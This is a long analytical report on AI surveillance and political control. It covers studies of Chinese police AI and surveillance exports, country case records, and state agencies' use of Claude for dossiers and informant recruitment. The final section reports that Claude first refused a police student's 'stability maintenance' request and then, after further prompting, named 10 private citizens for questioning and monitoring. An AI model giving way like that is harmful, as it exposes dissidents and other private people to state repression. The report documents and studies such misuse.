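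Prefectures did not have noticeably less unrest on average when their stock of AI was higher. At average weather, one standard deviation more AI is associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. The software may still have reduced unrest, since police buy it where unrest is likely, which could hide its effect. But the claim that AI suppresses unrest rests almost entirely on β₃.

Recognition software works on footage, so it should be more effective where police also have good cameras, and the estimates are consistent with this. A one-standard-deviation increase in the two together reduced the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. Cameras without the software had no detectable effect.

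A larger problem is that the stock of AI, unlike the weather, is not close to random. A prefecture that buys face recognition might also be better governed, or have a tougher police force. To test whether good local government explains the result, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought. The estimated β₃ for this AI is −0.04 and not statistically significant, compared with −0.23 for police AI. The difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the two estimates are treated as independent, so the test is weak evidence that police AI has a special effect. Controlling for past police hiring leaves the main result almost unchanged, and past unrest does not produce the same pattern. However, police may have acquired other tools at the same time, such as phone tracking or social media monitoring software, and these tests do not separate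 their effects from those of face recognition.

News reports are a doubtful measure of unrest in a country that censors its press. The 9,267 events average about 1,300 a year, and Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor recorded about as many in one quarter of 2025. The years and definitions differ, but GDELT very probably misses most protests. This would do little harm if the omissions were random. But if police with better surveillance were also better at keeping protests out of the news, for instance by finding whoever filmed them, AI would appear to reduce unrest when it had only reduced the number of reports.

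Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone, and that counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar. They also get similar results when they analyze protests, demands and threats separately, even though censors probably treat these differently. These answers are reasonable, but they don't rule out a link between local police surveillance and local reporting. The categories are also very broad. Only about a quarter of the events are protests, and the others include demands for material aid and threats of a boycott.

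The study also has no data on whom the software flagged, so it cannot settle whether false alarms limit surveillance, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue. It does not measure whether anyone became less likely to remove or constrain China's leaders. Beraja and colleagues write in the abstract that AI "entrenches the regime", but in a footnote they claim only that AI provides part of the state's coercive capacity, not that it is the main reason for China's political stability. The procurement data end in 2019 and the unrest data in 2020, before police could use today's language models to analyse messages and before the protests against zero-Covid.

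### What police contracts did for the companies

The feedback loop between police demand and the AI industry has better support. Three of the same economists had already studied how Chinese government contracts affect AI firms in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*. According to Beraja and colleagues' summary, firms that gained access to government data through such contracts went on to produce more commercial software. Firms can reuse police data for commercial software because using data for one purpose does not use it up. The earlier study did not establish whether the contracts strengthened the government, or whether politically motivated contracts had the same effect.

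*AI-tocracy* addresses the question of motive by examining each firm's first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Beraja and colleagues call these contracts "politically motivated" but acknowledge that they infer the motive from the timing. Two years after the contract, the firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five were for commercial customers and three or four for government. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contract, which makes it less likely that police simply picked firms that were already growing fast.

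Some of this gain may have come from the money rather than the data. Firms with police contracts produced about 10 more products than firms with contracts from other public bodies in the same troubled prefectures. Once Beraja and colleagues account for the size of the firm and the contract, the difference falls to about four and is no longer statistically significant. They consider this control too strict, because a large contract is one of the ways police demand helps a firm. When they identify the contracts using predicted rather than actual unrest, the difference is again about four, but it is statistically significant. They also find that firms with police contracts developed more software for storing and managing data, as one would expect if the police gave them a lot of data.

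If money explains most of the gain, surveillance has no special role in the loop. Political motive also seems to matter less than general police demand, because contracts in calmer prefectures did not lead to noticeably less commercial software.

The split between commercial and government software is less reliable than the total increase of about 10 products, which does not depend on classifying products by customer. Beraja and colleagues labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to classify the rest, with a median accuracy of 72 percent. They tried to err on the side of not calling a product commercial, but if the network still tended to mistake police products for commercial ones, the benefit to ordinary business would look larger than it was.

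Oddly, firms without contracts produced 24 more products in the two years after unrest in their home prefecture, more than twice the gain for firms that won police contracts. Beraja and colleagues suggest that some benefits may have spread between firms. But firms gained nothing when a neighbour won a politically motivated contract, so the contracts are unlikely to explain the increase. Unrest and software growth may also both happen in booming cities. That would affect the main estimate less, because many of the police contracts went to firms from elsewhere.

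Police contracts also seem to have helped firms sell abroad. A firm's likelihood of starting to export rose by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more after a police contract than after a contract with another public body, which Beraja and colleagues describe as a tripling. But they found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms, and only 1 percent of the firms with politically motivated police contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

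### Exports of surveillance AI

The same four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, study the buyers of this technology in a second paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, revised in April 2025. They collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. They began with the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news reports, and had people check each deal. Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals, 33 exporters and 92 importers. It mainly uses whether two countries traded at all, rather than their number of deals, because this is easier to compare with official records of trade in other goods. Only about 5 percent of the deals have a known value, so it is hard to tell how much each country spent.

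Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI than other countries do. The difference is in whom they buy it from:

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| With all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| With China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| With the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Because mature democracies are also richer on average, Beraja and colleagues control for GDP. They also control for distance and compare trade in AI with trade in other advanced goods, such as robotic and genomic products. They estimate that weak democracies and autocracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, beyond any such difference for the other goods. The standard error is about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 42 points. They find no similar difference for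 American exports.

This could be because Chinese products suit these governments better or cost less, or because Beijing subsidises the sales. Three of the 23 American firms in the data have publicly limited their sales, but a smaller and less certain version of the Chinese pattern appears even before the first firm did so in 2018. American firms might also avoid publicising deals with autocrats. This wouldn't affect the comparison among China's own customers, but it could make American exports look more concentrated in democracies than they are.

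Beraja and colleagues follow autocracies and weak democracies from year to year to test whether governments buy this technology in response to unrest. In a year with one standard deviation more unrest, a country was 7.3 percentage points more likely to make a deal with a Chinese exporter. The standard error is 4.1 points, so the estimate is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With controls for trade, GDP and each country's own trend, the estimate rises to between 9 and 10 points and just about reaches significance at that level. They find no similar increase in these countries' deals with American firms, or in mature democracies' deals with Chinese firms.

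Beraja and colleagues find the increase in the same year as the unrest, but none in the two years after it. Annual data cannot show whether a government signed the contract before or after the unrest began, and large surveillance projects can take months to negotiate. The measure of unrest is also much broader than in the Chinese study, covering 12 of GDELT's 20 main event types, including investigations, disapproval and coercion. One headline they give as an example of unrest is about police in Laos arresting eight activists who were planning protests. If crackdowns count as unrest, some of the link may exist because governments buy surveillance equipment during crackdowns.

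Beraja and colleagues also compare how election quality changed in 46 weak democracies and autocracies between the mid-2000s and about 2020. They measure quality by whether the opposition could run freely, whether the media were biased, and whether the elections were peaceful and monitored. Election quality declined more in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in these imports is associated with a fall of 0.56 on the election quality index, which typically varies by about 0.6 between such countries.

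This is a correlation because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the imports from the reasons for buying them. A president determined to stay in office may harass the opposition and order a camera network in the same year, and elections would become less fair even if the cameras never worked. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that a move towards greater control may have caused both the imports and the decline. Two of their other results fit that explanation. Imports from the United States have a similar, though less certain, association with decline, and imports of Chinese weapons also rise in years of unrest. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman put the case more strongly in *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, where they write that China's growing integration with developing countries appears to be doing the opposite of spreading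 democracy.

The trade study comes closest to measuring entrenchment directly when it counts how many of these countries became consolidated democracies. Only 1 of the 21 countries that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during high unrest did, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance. If the six transitions had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, the heavier importers would have had one or none about 11 percent of the time. Even a clearer gap would have the same problem as the election results, because rulers determined to stay in power may be more likely to buy the technology.

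### Other studies of surveillance and control

Other studies, using different data and methods, agree more about how governments use surveillance than about whether it reduces protest. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, January 2025) examines transfers of equipment and technology from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It uses countries that had not received a transfer to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without one, then looks for changes in digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and punishment for online posts.

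The main finding of Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* is that the effect of Huawei transfers depends on a country's existing political institutions. The transfers did not systematically increase repression in democracies, but democracies where elected leaders had weakened institutions and civil society, such as India, seemed more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media. This broadly agrees with the trade study, where election quality declined among weak democracies and autocracies that imported Chinese AI but not clearly among mature democracies. The Huawei study is evidence that governments use the technology politically, not that it entrenches them in power, and much of what Huawei supplies is not AI. The estimates could also be too high if some governments ordered the equipment because they had already decided to repress.

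Surveillance may change how a government treats its citizens even if protest stays the same. Xu (2020) argues that a government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep everyone content, which costs a lot of money. Once it can identify them, it can repress them and spend less on everyone else. PoliSciData's *Digital Surveillance Shifts Authoritarian Tactics* describes the study's design, which compares changes across Chinese counties as they acquired surveillance systems at different times. If Xu is right, protest counts do not measure all the harm to citizens, who may lose public spending as well as the freedom to organise.

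The evidence on protest itself is inconsistent. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, offers one explanation, which is that researchers have treated different technologies as one. It argues that visible cameras make people restrain themselves or move their activities elsewhere, while algorithms let the authorities identify people and intervene. This fits the finding in *AI-tocracy* that cameras reduced the effect of weather on protest only when police also had recognition software.

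Cameras alone seem to reduce crime. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime visible in public. Their instrument is whether a city already had camera manufacturers, which made it likely to install more cameras. This design is in one respect stronger than the test of unrest in *AI-tocracy*, because it isolates differences in the surveillance itself rather than only in the weather. It is still valid only if the manufacturers did not affect crime in other ways, such as by providing jobs.

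*Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, an earlier version of the crime study by Feng, Ma and colleagues, also links denser surveillance to a greater sense of security and more satisfaction with the government. People might therefore protest less because they feel safer rather than because they are afraid. But if that were the main reason for the result in *AI-tocracy*, cameras alone should also have reduced unrest, and they did not.

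## Records of surveillance systems in use, by country

Court files, leaks, official findings and the accounts of people the police caught can sometimes show whom a surveillance system identified or what the police did next, which purchase records and protest counts can't. These sources provide good evidence that officials used such systems for political control in Xinjiang, Henan, Moscow and Iran. Elsewhere, these sources often establish only that a government has the equipment and that its critics are worried about it.

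### Xinjiang and Henan

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police data system in Xinjiang, the western Chinese region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The regional Public Security Bureau developed it, and the government justifies it on security grounds. According to Sania and colleagues, it combines biometric and medical records with data on residents' locations, utility use and digital communications. It also draws on databases with little connection to policing, such as one of second-hand cars. Officials can report residents' religious practices, including donating to a mosque or preaching without authorisation. Several algorithms connected to cameras are meant to detect whether a face is Uyghur.

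The authorities used the platform to select Uyghurs for detention and re-education camps. Investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite found that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined whom to detain. Such a rule can flag everyone who has done a listed thing, however innocent, without estimating whether any of them is dangerous. AI mattered more in gathering the data these rules used. Some of the reported indicators, such as changes in facial expression and skin pores, have no plausible link to crime.

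The mass detentions are evidence against the argument that false positives restrain autocrats. The evidence is much less clear on how much the platform added to the region's checkpoints, informants and camps. The authorities have not disclosed results from its pilot, and outsiders know little about any oversight of it.

The clearest official confirmation of political misuse in China concerns phone apps meant to control the spread of Covid. The apps gave each user a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could stop its holder from travelling, entering public places or even leaving home. In 2022, depositors at several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings after a corruption scandal. When some of them travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, that June to demand their money, their codes turned red, although they had no known exposure to the virus.

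After an outcry in the Chinese press and online, the city's Communist Party disciplinary body confirmed that 1,317 depositors had improperly received red codes, and it punished five officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian say only that officials reportedly assigned the codes.

To do this, the officials needed a list of depositors and permission to edit a database, but they did not need to predict who would protest or match faces. The Henan case is therefore strong evidence that officials will turn a system built for another purpose against protesters, though it shows little about what AI adds. The codes did not end the protests. On 10 July hundreds of depositors demonstrated outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, and men in plain clothes violently broke up the crowd. The authorities then began repaying the smaller depositors.

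### Hong Kong's cameras and its "AI City Brain"

On 16 September 2026 Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, announced an "AI City Brain" that would combine data from across the government. The first phase will cost HK$200 million and connect about 30 government bodies. According to The Standard's *AI recommendations will be human-validated under ‘AI city brain’ system*, the security secretary, Chris Tang, told legislators that the system would forecast floods and recommend responses, which staff would check before acting. He also said it would collect no new data from outside the government.

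The day after Lee's announcement, Chief Secretary Eric Chan said that the system was "absolutely not" for monitoring individuals, catching thieves or investigating crime, as am730's *施政報告2026｜建AI「城市大腦」 司長陳國基澄清：絕非用作個人監控或捉賊* (2026) reports in Chinese. The first systems due to connect deal with landslides, flooding and traffic lights, which fits his description. Officials studied similar projects in Shanghai and Hangzhou and expect Hong Kong's to take six to nine years to mature. They may later invite private organisations to join.

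The City Brain will also receive data from SmartView, the police camera network. Chan said that the cameras can monitor traffic in real time and so help adjust the lights, and that the data in the City Brain are not citizens' personal data (林, 2026, *施政報告｜AI城市大腦首階段耗資2億 陳國基稱非監控 不涉私隱*). The claim about personal data would be false if SmartView supplied faces or number plates linked to names, rather than only vehicle counts. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) notes in its *Digital Rights Report* (2026) that the plan also includes a police-led platform for major incidents, and objects that there are no clear limits on who can see the data or how long the government keeps them.

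Even if Chan's denial is accurate, the police can follow individuals through SmartView itself. They switched on its face recognition on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. They can search old footage for a suspect or get a live alert when a wanted or missing person passes a camera. They may use it to prevent and detect crime and to protect public safety, public order and national security. National security is a political matter in Hong Kong, because critics say the national security law imposed after the 2019 protests has silenced dissent.

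The Straits Times reports that the Smart View network has about 5,000 cameras, while The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* reports more than 10,000. Both give a target of 60,000 by 2028. The police are also connecting cameras in shopping malls. They lack the computing resources to run face recognition on every camera, so they won't do that, but they can run it on chosen cameras around the clock.

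The police generally delete video after 30 days. They will keep face-recognition data longer, for about 180 days according to an unnamed source in The Standard. Someone disputing a match from four months ago could therefore find that the footage has been deleted.

Officers must pass two internal tests before viewing footage. The police say they consulted the Privacy Commissioner and based their procedures on an independent assessment. A year earlier, the commissioner's office declined to say whether anyone had consulted it, according to NDTV's *Hong Kong To Have 60,000 Surveillance Cameras With AI Facial Recognition* (2025). Neither newspaper describes a case in which police used SmartView's face recognition against a government critic, so this report lists Hong Kong under capability for now.

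### The Moscow metro

Sania and colleagues write that Moscow introduced Sfera, the face-recognition system in its metro, as a modernisation that would make it easier for passengers to pay. The system draws on passport databases and on records from public services and local administration. Its developers trained its models partly on data from a mobile app for doxxing (exposing people's personal details, usually so that others can harass them).

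According to reports that Sania and colleagues cite, police had detained 141 Moscow residents by 2022 for taking part in protests, after Sfera identified them. Many people who had joined earlier anti-government protests also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

The police could make those arrests without software to predict who might protest. They could put people who had already protested on a watchlist, then wait for one of them to enter the metro. The list could still be a poor guide to who was planning anything, but the police may not have cared about that.

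Russian police arrested Nikolay Glukhin in the metro after his one-man protest in 2019, and his case led to the main court ruling on a face recognition system. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian law lacked detailed rules on when police could use face recognition and strong safeguards against abuse. It also found that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence met no pressing social need. The Court did not hold that police may never use face recognition.

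The judgment has had little effect in Moscow. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. The Court could still hear the case because the events came before that date, but Russia had already passed a law refusing to carry out the Court's newer judgments. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data also exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement work from its restrictions. The ruling matters more as a precedent in countries that still accept the Court's authority.

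The political use of surveillance cameras in Moscow is therefore well established, but their effect on protest is not. Russian police detained thousands of people at anti-war demonstrations in 2022 by ordinary means, and courts began to impose long sentences for criticising the war. Either the arrests or the sentences could have deterred people from protesting, even without cameras.

### Iran's hijab cameras

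Iranian law requires women to cover their hair and bodies. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who did not comply. Police announced in April 2023 that they would identify offenders from camera images and send them warnings. By then many women were going uncovered as an act of protest, so enforcing the dress code was also a response to a political movement.

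The cameras did not restore compliance. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that even before the uprising of January 2026, the technology was failing to stop women from appearing uncovered in public as an act of civil disobedience. Identifying offenders helps the police less as the number of offenders grows. Cameras can send thousands of warnings a day at little cost, but officials still have to impound the cars, hear the cases and respond to public anger.

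In January 2026 millions of people took to the streets across all 31 of Iran's provinces, in the largest protests since 1979. The government put the protests down with live ammunition and foreign militias. Cameras had not made mass protest impossible, but more people might have protested, or protested sooner, without the surveillance. The hijab cameras also had a narrower purpose than preventing an uprising.

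Iran's elected institutions did not restrain hijab enforcement. Parliament passed a harsher hijab law in 2024. The Supreme National Security Council, a body of senior officials and commanders, suspended the law that December, apparently because it feared unrest. Women's willingness to disobey in large numbers seems to have limited enforcement more than any court did.

### Eleven African governments

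In much of Africa, surveillance cameras come in "smart city" or "safe city" packages with a command centre, software, training and maintenance. Britain's Institute of Development Studies produced the widest survey of these systems, *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026), with the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists, analysts and academics. Researchers with experience of each country wrote separate reports on face and number-plate recognition in public places in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The Open Society Foundation paid for the work, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

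The survey found that the 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion. Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, together more than half of that total. The researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine, according to the institute's announcement in Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). They therefore believe the true total is higher.

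It is less certain that the money bought AI. TechAfrica News (2026) links Nigeria's $470 million to the National Public Security Communication System, which was to give the police nationwide surveillance and video conferencing. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, records that Nigeria signed the $470 million contract with the Chinese company ZTE on 7 August 2010. Face recognition that could pick people out of crowds became practical only some years later. Nigeria may have added it since, but almost a quarter of the $2 billion seems to come from a contract that was originally for police communications. The total is therefore better evidence of spending on surveillance infrastructure than on AI.

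China Eximbank, a state bank, financed 85 percent of the Nigerian contract with a $399.5 million loan, and Nigeria paid the rest. The loan had a 20-year term, a seven-year grace period and a fixed interest rate of 2.5 percent. AidData calculates a grant element of about 52 percent, meaning that roughly half of the money was in effect a gift compared with a commercial loan.

Such loans usually set conditions on what the borrower buys. In an example from Semafor, a $250 million loan from the same bank might require cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE would build and service. Companies from Israel, South Korea and the United States also sell surveillance equipment in Africa, but Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, according to the South China Morning Post. A government that buys the whole package depends on the supplier for repairs and upgrades.

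Evidence of political use varies a lot within the survey. Wairagala Wakabi, one of its editors, said in CIVICUS's *AI* (2026) that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use face recognition to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. For Zimbabwe, the institute's announcement reports only that government critics fear such targeting, and their fear isn't evidence that police searched for them.

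Researchers found cameras in Mozambique in places where the opposition is concentrated. The placement could be deliberate, but opposition parties are often strongest in cities, where there is also more traffic and crime, so any camera network would probably cover many of their supporters. A better test would compare camera coverage in opposition districts with coverage in other districts that have similar crime and population density.

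African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* recounts a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei technicians had helped security agencies in Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents, including the movement of the Ugandan politician Bobi Wine and opposition bloggers in Zambia. Huawei denied wrongdoing, and both governments disputed the account. Ugandan police confirmed that they were installing a Huawei camera system with face recognition across the country. Their confirmation is evidence of surveillance capability, but it doesn't show that the cameras played any part in the alleged spying.

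Kenya is a similar case. The same essay cites Amnesty International's findings that the authorities and allied groups used surveillance, disinformation and online intimidation against youth protests in 2024 and 2025, in a crackdown with at least 128 deaths and more than 3,000 arrests. The protesters organised through phones, hashtags and livestreams, which the police could follow without smart-city cameras.

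### India, Hungary and the United States

Elected governments have also used face recognition at protests or threatened to. Police in Delhi sent vans with 360-degree cameras to mass youth protests in 2026, which began over leaked exam papers. Software in the vans scanned the crowds and flagged people whose faces matched police databases, according to *AI for Individual Rights*, a newsletter from the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments and takes the activists' side. The newsletter does not report how many matches the software made or whether police acted on any of them, so even if its account is right, it doesn't establish that police used the software to punish anyone for protesting.

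Activists have brought one case before the Delhi High Court and another before India's Supreme Court. They want the judges to declare the surveillance unconstitutional, order the police to destroy the data, and set clearer limits on face recognition. India has no statute specifically on police use of face recognition, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, and that the state needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionate means to restrict it. The outcomes could depend on whether general police powers are a sufficient legal basis for scanning everyone in a crowd.

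In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that broke the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, a ban aimed at the annual Pride march in Budapest. The law let police use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned event and fine them up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros. Police banned the march, but the city's mayor declared it a municipal event, and on 28 June far more people took part than in any earlier year. The police then announced that they would not penalise those who attended.

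The threat of identification clearly did not prevent a large turnout. It may have kept some people away, but the ban also drew first-time Pride attendees who came because the government had forbidden it. Cameras can identify everyone in a crowd of 100,000, but the authorities then have to decide whether to pursue a case against each person.

In the United States the main concern is immigration enforcement. Since 2025 agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to compare faces with images in government databases. In April 2025 the agency gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which combines records to help officials choose and track people for deportation. Both tools have an ordinary legal purpose, and the claim that they are used politically rests mainly on activists' accounts. For example,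 activists around Minneapolis said agents had told American citizens that they were being recorded with face recognition. Those accounts could be evidence of intimidation even if no agent ran a search.

Private cameras add to what federal agents can find out. Flock Safety, an American company, has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Many of its customers are businesses and homeowners' associations, which own the data they collect. Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing with the police gave federal agencies a way around state laws on the data. Officers have to record a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Flock can't detect when a user abuses the system.

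No single official could order such a scattered network to track the president's opponents, which is some protection. The network is also hard to regulate, because closing one route to the data leaves many others open. In November 2025 a federal judge addressed part of the problem by halting the tax authority's sharing of taxpayers' addresses with ICE.

### Testing the public-safety case

Governments usually defend these systems as protection against crime and terrorism, and the argument has some merit. Face recognition can find a missing person with dementia, a use that Hong Kong's police promote. The study by Ma, Xu and colleagues linked denser camera networks in Chinese cities to a faster fall in crime. That finding supports using cameras, but it doesn't justify adding software that identifies everyone who walks past.

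Hong Kong's own figures have the same weakness. By October 2025, when SmartView had nearly 4,000 cameras, the police credited it with 787 arrests, and by November 2026 with more than 2,800 arrests and nearly 2,200 solved cases. They gave these figures as they were switching on face recognition, so most or all of the arrests reflect ordinary footage. The totals also include any cases that officers would have solved anyway through witnesses or phone records.

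The survey found "no compelling evidence" that smart-city surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 African countries studied. This does not show that the surveillance had no effect, which would require comparing crime figures from before and after it was introduced. Still, governments should justify the spending, and one that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on surveillance could pay for such a study.

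The researchers also question why Senegal and Zambia needed the systems. Inter Press Service reports the institute's claim that these countries have no terrorist threat or serious crime problem, which is hard to believe of any country. CIVICUS reports Wakabi's more careful claim that both have relatively low terrorism threats. A low threat weakens the argument that terrorism justified the systems, but the governments may have wanted the cameras for traffic or theft.

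In a trial in Kazakhstan, police in the Karaganda region sent a robot dog with face recognition to public celebrations that drew more than 115,000 people over two days. It flagged four people, none of whom was accused of anything worse than unpaid debts, HRF reports. This suggests that such a system might find little serious crime, though two days are too few to judge the technology. A government could use the same hardware to look for activists by loading a list of them.

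### What courts, parliaments and the press could stop

Outside checks mostly came after the police had used a system, and they worked best where someone independent of the police could see the records and give an order that officials would obey. In Moscow, the European Court could see the records but could not give an order that officials would obey. In Henan, public anger led the party to discipline its own officials, but depositors had no independent court to protect them the next time. People in India and the United States can at least take the government to court, although police can keep using a system for months or years before a ruling.

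Parliaments have done less to limit surveillance. The Hungarian and Iranian parliaments passed laws that expanded enforcement. In the 11 African countries, parliaments rarely know how the systems operate or who has access to the data. According to CIVICUS, none of these 11 countries has a law that adequately protects rights.

Amsterdam built software called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud. During testing, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens, and city officials dismantled it after a series of bias audits. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, it is the only one that officials formally dismantled. The stakes were lower than in political policing, since no one's hold on power depended on catching welfare fraud.

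| Place | Capability | Documented political use | Evidence of effect | Legal remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Xinjiang | IJOP combines camera, biometric and personal data | Strong: selection of Uyghurs for detention | Mass detention; the software's own contribution is unknown | No effective remedy known |
| China: Henan | Health codes that could block travel | Strong: a party body confirmed 1,317 improper red codes | Depositors protested again the next month | Party discipline for five officials |
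| Hong Kong | SmartView can track faces; City Brain planned for 2028 | None in the reports cited here | Arrest totals mostly predate face recognition | Internal police rules; consultation with the privacy commissioner |
| Russia: Moscow | Metro cameras with face recognition | Strong: Glukhin judgment; reports of 141 protest detentions | Individual arrests; effect on protest unknown | European Court ruling that Russia does not carry out |
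| Iran | Street cameras that detect uncovered women | Strong: enforcement against a protest movement | Defiance continued; mass protests in January 2026 | No effective remedy known |
| 11 African countries | Smart-city systems costing at least $2 billion | Varies: alleged in Uganda and Zimbabwe, suspected in Mozambique | No compelling evidence of less crime; activists report fear | No adequate law in any of the 11 |
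| India | Camera vans with live face recognition | Reported scanning of protest crowds | Unknown | Two constitutional cases |
| Hungary | Legal power to identify people at banned assemblies | Written into the 2025 law; police penalised no one for attending Pride that year | Record attendance despite the threat | Hungarian and European courts |
| United States | ICE face-recognition app, combined records, private plate readers | Activists' accounts of intimidation | Unknown | Federal courts, which halted one data-sharing scheme in 2025 |

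## Language models in the hands of police and intelligence agencies

Language models can now do much of the work that security agencies have always paid analysts to do, such as reading what people wrote after attending a protest, translating it and drafting a memo for a supervisor. Face recognition can identify who attended, but it can't do these tasks. The evidence that agencies use language models this way is unusually direct, because some of them did so on an American company's servers and the company published an account of it.

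Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who used Claude, the company's family of language models, for surveillance between January and July 2026.

### From collected posts to a dossier

The model usually comes in the middle of the process, after other software has gathered posts, news articles or chat messages. It translates them and turns each into a record with fixed fields, such as the writer's location and apparent politics. It can then rank the records by political sensitivity, combine everything about one person into a dossier that follows the agency's template, and draft a report in official style. People still choose the targets, and officers decide whether to question anyone.

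How much labour this saves varies. One operation in China produced briefings for officials from 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. An analyst spending ten minutes on each would need five hours for 30, so the model replaced roughly one person's working day. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Someone reading a tweet every ten seconds would need about 54 eight-hour days to read them all. But Anthropic calls this social-network analysis, so ordinary software that Claude helped to write may have done much of the sorting.

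Agencies may gain more from the models' language skills. In another Chinese operation, someone who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. The model drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked the messages for mistakes. The operator also used it to turn conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people who might be open to recruitment, noting who was short of money or had relatives in Xinjiang.

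Faster reading doesn't solve the problem of finding a few real opponents among millions of people. One commercial system attached a confidence rating to each guess about a person's politics, but such a rating is not a measured error rate. In many of the Chinese cases, though, the authorities already knew whom they were interested in and needed a summary of that person's activities, which is much easier to produce than a prediction about a stranger.

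### Chinese police and intelligence work on Claude

The operation against religious groups produced "personnel research drafts", investigative "clue reports" and daily digests. Its targets included senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The templates covered each target's activities concerning China, any scandals, and a *zhuashou* ("grab handle"), something officials could use as leverage. The operators also collected birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings.

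Anthropic writes that a unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Its detailed account describes one operator doing a team's work but doesn't explain how the company knows the unit's earlier size, so the evidence for lost jobs is weaker than the evidence for the dossiers.

Anthropic links local police and state security bodies to a separate set of cases in which the targets included organisers of Tiananmen Square commemorations. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to run a monitoring system that queried a government surveillance database and sent daily reports to supervisors. A local state security bureau produced briefings on overseas dissidents and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

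In the third case, a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens and grouped them by the action to be taken, such as stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for questioning, and watching their movements. Anthropic does not report what happened to these people.

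HRIC dates the operation against religious groups to between December 2025 and August 2026, but Anthropic's whole report covers that period, including cases of fraud, hacking and weapons. The surveillance cases fall between January and July.

Anthropic is more certain about who was behind some of the operations than others:

| Work done with Claude | Who Anthropic thinks did it | Stated confidence |
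|---|---|---|
| Dossiers on religious figures | A government-aligned operation in China | None given |
| "Stability maintenance" | A city cyber police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau | None given |
| Briefings on dissidents and foreign news | A contractor with Chinese government clients | Medium |
| Recruiting informants in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
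| Profiling Iranians | Units associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies | High |

The company's evidence connecting the religious dossiers to the Chinese state was partly that the targets closely matched the priorities of the Chinese bodies that manage religion. The activity also appeared to come from China, and one user claimed to be an information security officer for the state. A private contractor hoping to win government work might choose the same targets and use the same official vocabulary. The cyber police unit's access to a government surveillance database is harder to explain without an official connection.

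### Iran and Mali

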